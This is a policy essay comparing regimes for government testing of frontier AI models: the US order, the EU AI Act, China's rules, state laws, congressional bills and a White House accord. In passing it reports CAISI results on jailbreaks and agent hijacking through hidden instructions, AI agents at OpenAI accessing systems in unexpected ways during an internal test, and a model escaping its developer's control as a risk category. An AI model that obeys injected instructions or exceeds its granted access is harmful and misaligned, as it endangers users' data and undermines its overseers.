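The order is voluntary on paper, but Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's briefing, calls it the most far-reaching federal venture into the AI market so far. Biden's 2023 order required some developers to notify the government before training and to share their own test results, but it did not encourage them to hand over their models. Trump's order does encourage this, though it compels less than Biden's did.

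Other lawyers expect the request to become hard to refuse. Ropes & Gray writes that voluntary frameworks tend to become "de facto standards of care" when most of an industry joins. A company that skipped the review might then look careless to customers or a court. Wiley (2026), in *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity*, says participation may be close to mandatory because a company that stays out risks damage to its reputation and scrutiny on national security grounds. These are forecasts by firms that sell advice on the subject, so companies' experience since then is better evidence.

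Meta's experience suggests that companies can still choose whether to sign. The administration pressed Meta to do so, but it is not known to have penalized the company for delaying, and the White House kept inviting it to meetings. This is only partial evidence, because Meta said it intended to sign. No large US developer appears to have publicly refused outright.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how much pressure the government can apply when a company refuses a request. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to lower its guardrails on autonomous weapons. Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also set out a plan to phase out Anthropic's tools across the government over six months. A federal judge later called the designation "Orwellian", and two lawsuits were unresolved in May, according to Tom's Hardware.

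That dispute was about how the military could use Anthropic's models. Anthropic was cooperating with CAISI and renegotiated its testing agreement during the dispute, so the case isn't evidence that the government punishes companies for declining tests. But any developer deciding how to answer a government request would have noticed what happened to a company that refused, and that the courts offered some protection, but slowly.

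The strongest evidence of compulsion is from June, when export controls took Fable 5 offline and OpenAI then accepted a limit on GPT-5.6 Sol that it disliked. Neither action relied on the order, which compels nobody by itself. But officials have other powers that make their requests hard for a large US company to refuse. Those powers have much less effect on a developer that has no federal contracts and has already published its weights.

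### What governments can test without consent

Once a model is on sale, testers can buy query access like any other customer. If the developer publishes the weights, testers can examine the model much more thoroughly.

CAISI published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models in September 2025. Under a common jailbreaking technique, the most secure of the three, R1-0528, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models tested. CAISI also tested agents for hijacking, in which someone hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as the US models to follow such instructions.

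The hijacking result is useful to any business that wants to build an agent on DeepSeek's model, since a hijacked agent might send passwords to a stranger. The jailbreak result is less informative about determined criminals, who can download the weights and remove the refusals. Even a model that scored 8% would not have stopped them for long, so the risk from them depends on how capable the model is.

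Such tests happen after release, so CAISI could not have asked the developers of DeepSeek or Kimi models to delay or fix them first. Officials can still warn users and decide which models the government will run. A House bill, the China FIREWALL Act, would bar Chinese open-weight models from government devices.

The August framework reportedly leaves out open-weight models. Some US companies that publish weights are unsure whether they could submit a model for review, according to Nolan. This gap is odd because published weights can't be recalled, which makes a review before release more valuable.

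### Binding rules in Europe, China and the American states

The EU AI Act gives regulators stronger enforcement powers over frontier models than any other law in force in Europe or the United States. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which the law presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must itself evaluate such a model, including by simulating attacks, reduce the risks it finds, and report serious incidents.

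Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, request access to a model through a programming interface or its source code, and evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Refusing access for an evaluation is one ground for a fine, which can reach 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

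The Act does not require the Commission to approve a model before release, so the Commission will probably do most of its own testing afterwards. If these powers had existed in March 2025, Google could still have released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a government test. But it would have had to evaluate the model itself, and it would have risked a fine if it had refused the Commission access.

China comes closer to requiring approval before release. Since August 2023, companies have had to complete a security assessment and file with the authorities before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The process focuses heavily on prohibited content, including political content, and doesn't apply to models that a company doesn't offer to the Chinese public. A completed filing is therefore weak evidence about whether a model can break into a network or how safely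 its developer uses it internally.

American states have mostly required disclosure. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish how they manage severe risks and to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. It doesn't set up a government laboratory to test models before release. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028.

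An annual audit can show whether a company follows its own safety procedures, but it can't serve as a review of each release. OpenAI released GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra within 131 days in 2026, so an annual auditor could arrive to find all three already on sale.

### Bills in Congress

The American AI Security Act comes closest to making the June order compulsory. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November 2026. Developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models before release and again after any substantial modification, along with information on training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would examine whether the models could hack or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, so the review would cover more than the order does.

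The NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that Gottheimer thinks private testing organisations are useful but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government.

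The FRONTIER Act, by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, relies more on the companies. It would require safety assessments, independent audits and incident reports. The Commerce Secretary could suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Few other proposals would let the government intervene before a company releases a model.

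Much of the argument over that bill is about whether it should override state AI laws. The bill grew out of a June draft that would have overridden them for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's objection that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. By November, Trahan was reworking the bill to override only weaker state laws. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

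The AI Kill Switch Act would deal with accidents after release. Its sponsors, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Companies would have to keep the ability to shut down their systems, and would have to report serious incidents within 15 days. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown, and a company that defied an emergency order could owe $20 million a day.

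But the bill would probably not have applied to the breach. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that it covers systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing. OpenAI's agents were running an internal test with an unreleased model. The bill also applies only if an operator earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. Read literally, that requirement could exempt a completely new model for its first months on sale.

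Two senior Democrats who work on technology policy want a larger role for civilian agencies. Senator Mark Warner has proposed that NIST lead a process to test and verify models, and Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reported on Senator Cantwell's principles in October. The House science committee's bill on CAISI would not require developers to give CAISI anything.

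Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review large developers and would have to report any imminent risk of the kinds the bill lists to the department within 72 hours. The department could block a model only by persuading a federal judge that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other agency could suspend a model, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

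This would have made the Fable suspension much harder to impose, which is presumably part of its appeal to Anthropic. Commerce would have had to show a judge that one narrow jailbreak could lead to a disaster on that scale. A court hearing would protect companies from arbitrary orders, but the threshold is so high that officials might have to wait until a danger was obvious.

None of these bills is likely to become law easily. Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, but Trump can veto what they pass. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans. Bills that the outgoing Congress doesn't pass before it ends in January must be reintroduced in the next one.

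### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) signed a one-page accord committing them to "four layers of controls and audits", including internal evaluations, audits by an outside firm and reviews by each company's board. Trump called the standards "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves, according to CBS News.

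At the December meeting where officials and companies set dates for these controls, the companies also agreed to monitor whether their models "access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", CNA reported. OpenAI's agents did this over the summer. Good monitoring could catch problems that a test before release would miss.

The accord's weakness is that each company hires its own auditor. An auditor that depends on a client's fees has a reason to avoid offending that client. Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest, but US law requires public companies to be audited, and regulators set standards for the auditors and can punish them. Under the accord, a company that ignored its auditor would face embarrassment at most.

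Private auditors may nevertheless see more than government testers do, as OpenAI's agreements with outside evaluators suggest. A better arrangement might keep private auditors but require them to report serious dangers to the government, as Anthropic's draft bill does.

| Scheme | Who tests or checks | When | Power over a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The developer; the Commission can also evaluate | Mostly after release for the Commission | Restriction, recall and fines |
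| China's filing rules | The company and the authorities | Before a public service launches | No launch without a filing |
| New York's RAISE Act | The developer | Continuing duties from 2027 | Penalties, but no approval of releases |
| Illinois SB 315 | Independent auditors | Annually from 2028 | An audit, not an approval |
| American AI Security Act (bill) | The NSA | Up to 60 days before release | Release generally depends on its recommendations |
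| FRONTIER Act (bill) | The developer and independent auditors | Continuing | Emergency suspension by Commerce |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | No test; the company reports incidents | After an incident | Shutdown order by Homeland Security |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Registered outside evaluators | Regularly | Suspension by a federal judge |
| White House accord | The company and an auditor it hires | Controls due by early 2027 | None |

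### The case against mandatory review

Opponents of mandatory review object most often to delay. The American AI Security Act could hold a model for 60 days before release and again after each substantial modification. Defenders would have to wait too, unless they got the model early. Reviews of successive models can overlap, however, so the delays would not add up, and each launch would come at most 60 days later. The rule on modifications is more worrying, because it could hold up an urgent repair to a safeguard. A sensible law would let developers make such repairs immediately, with review afterwards.

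Delay also depends on staff. If five developers each released four models a year, the NSA would have 20 reviews to do. It would have an average of one or two under way at a time if each took 30 days, and three or four if each took 60. That seems manageable for a well-funded agency, but launches tend to cluster, and modified models would add to the total. Because the bill's deadline protects companies from endless reviews, an overworked agency would let models through unexamined.

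A second objection is cost, since lawyers, secure facilities and staff with clearances are a minor expense for Google but could be a serious one for a start-up. Lawmakers can exempt small developers with thresholds, such as the AI Kill Switch Act's additional threshold of $100 million in training costs. But a cheaply trained model can still be dangerous, and training costs fall over time.

Critics also fear capture, where the largest companies shape the rules to suit themselves. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, similarly complains that the present system is a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". His objection supports less review, but it can also support a public law, because a bill is public, unlike the August framework, and federal agencies usually have to take public comments on a regulation. Ropes & Gray notes that the classified criteria under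 the June order won't go through that process.

Public rules don't prevent regulatory capture, since large companies can afford to comment on every draft. Trahan wants oversight in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned", while Gottheimer would rely on the NSA because it has specialists with security clearances. A civilian agency could run the process and publish its decisions while the NSA did the classified tests.

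The objection that has mattered most to Trump is competition with China, which he cited when he postponed the June order. A mandatory review would slow US developers, while Chinese companies could keep publishing weights that American officials see only on release day. In the worst case, the US lead would shrink by the length of the review, and Chinese open-weight models are already close behind.

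American developers already face delays of unpredictable length, as happened with Sol and Fable. A company can plan around a fixed 30 days more easily than around a sudden request or order. Chinese developers also face review, since they must file before offering a service to the public in China. But no American law could make DeepSeek submit its weights before publishing them, so even under a well-designed mandatory review, the government would test some capable models only after anyone could download them.
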